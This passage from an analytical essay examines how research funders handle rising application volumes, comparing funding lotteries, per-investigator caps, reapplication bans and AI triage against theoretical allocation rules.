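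The Swiss National Science Foundation's method looks more like the optimal rule. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) describes how the foundation estimates each proposal's quality with a margin of error, then sets a provisional funding line at the mth best estimate. It funds proposals whose whole interval lies above the line, rejects those wholly below it, and holds a lottery among the rest for the remaining money. As under the optimal rule, the clearly strongest proposals are certain to be funded. But the clearly weakest still have no chance, and reviewers still read every proposal.

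The funders also have different reasons for using lotteries. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding* reports that their strongest motive is fairness once peer review has reached its limits, followed by aims such as saving panel time and backing riskier work. Goldberg and colleagues prove that uncertainty alone can't justify a lottery for a funder who knows how review scores relate to quality and wants the highest expected value. A lottery's expected value is an average over the selections it might produce, and the best of those selections is at least as good as the average. They do defend lotteries for funders who can't put probabilities on their errors and want to protect against the worst case.

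The proof treats the review scores as given. In the models of costly checks, proposers choose what to report after seeing the rule, so a lottery can improve the reports. Once honest reports are in, the same argument applies, so the overseer would do better to cancel the lottery and accept the best claims. The overseer therefore has to commit to the lottery as firmly as to the checks.

A German funding line holds a lottery before peer review. Applicants send an expression of interest of at most 1,500 characters, and the funder randomly draws 500 eligible applicants to submit full proposals for review, according to Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’*. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) reports that after the change, the number of female applicants rose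 by 10%, the number of funded projects led by women rose by 23%, and the estimated cost of the process fell by 68%.

This scheme picks at random which applicants to check, and every winner has passed a review. It resembles inspection without claims, and it makes no use of what applicants know about their own ideas. Much of the effort saved probably comes from applicants writing fewer full proposals. The allocation models leave out the work of writing proposals, which is reasonable when AI generates them but not when people write them.

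An overseer could also track proposals accepted by lot to learn what an average one is worth. The first decision depends on that number. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues did something similar in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, using the New Zealand draw as a randomized trial. They followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years and compared winners with losers.

### Limits on how much each source can submit

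Other funders restrict the number of applications instead. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, accepts at most six applications per principal investigator per calendar year, starting with its September 2025 deadline. NIH (2025) explains that large numbers of applications from one person may unfairly strain review, and that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 in a single round. The limit affects few people, since NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) reports that 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six in 2024.

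The optimal rules don't limit how many proposals each source can submit, because they take the number of proposals as fixed. A cap protects the conditions those rules need by stopping one source from diluting a lottery or using up the checks. It can also raise the average quality of submissions without any checks, if applicants know which of their proposals are best. For example, if an investigator has 40 proposals with types spread uniformly between 0 and 1 and submits the best six, those six will average 0.91 instead of 0.50. An AI system that can't rank its own work would submit six average proposals, so the cap wouldn't improve quality.

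A cap on proposals also needs a rule for whose limit each proposal counts towards. Wake Forest CTSI's *Research Administration Network Update* (2026) explains that an application counts towards an investigator's limit of six only if it names that person as a principal investigator. NIH has also consulted on a different cap, on the number of grants one person can hold at once. Its *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026) reports that respondents warned that investigators could hand over the formal role and keep control of the work. With AI-generated proposals, it would be even easier to get around a cap by opening another account.

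The European Research Council planned to lengthen its bans on reapplying after an unsuccessful application, but mostly withdrew the plan within a fortnight after more than 1,000 scientists signed a letter against it, according to Times Higher Education's *If the ERC is the victim of its own success*. In the theory, a penalty beyond losing the good does reduce the number of checks needed. But that penalty is for false claims, whereas these bans would have been for low scores, which honest applicants can also receive. Demand has kept growing, with 7,710 applications in the latest call for Starting Grants, up 60% in a year, according to ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies*. A former panel member considers AI a major cause, but the council had also widened eligibility, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

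UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder, has announced several measures for October (UKRI, 2026). They include managing demand through research organisations, testing an initial triage by its own staff, and interviewing applicants for higher-risk awards. The interviews fit the theory well because they add checks where accepting a bad proposal would do the most harm. UKRI will at first test AI assessment only on past applications.

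A UKRI-funded cybersecurity call had already gone further by using AI to remove half of the applications before any person read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After a backlash, the funder, CRANE, said it would reassess all the applications, as Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reports. An overseer who uses an automatic filter to save checks should therefore reserve some for proposals that the filter rejects.
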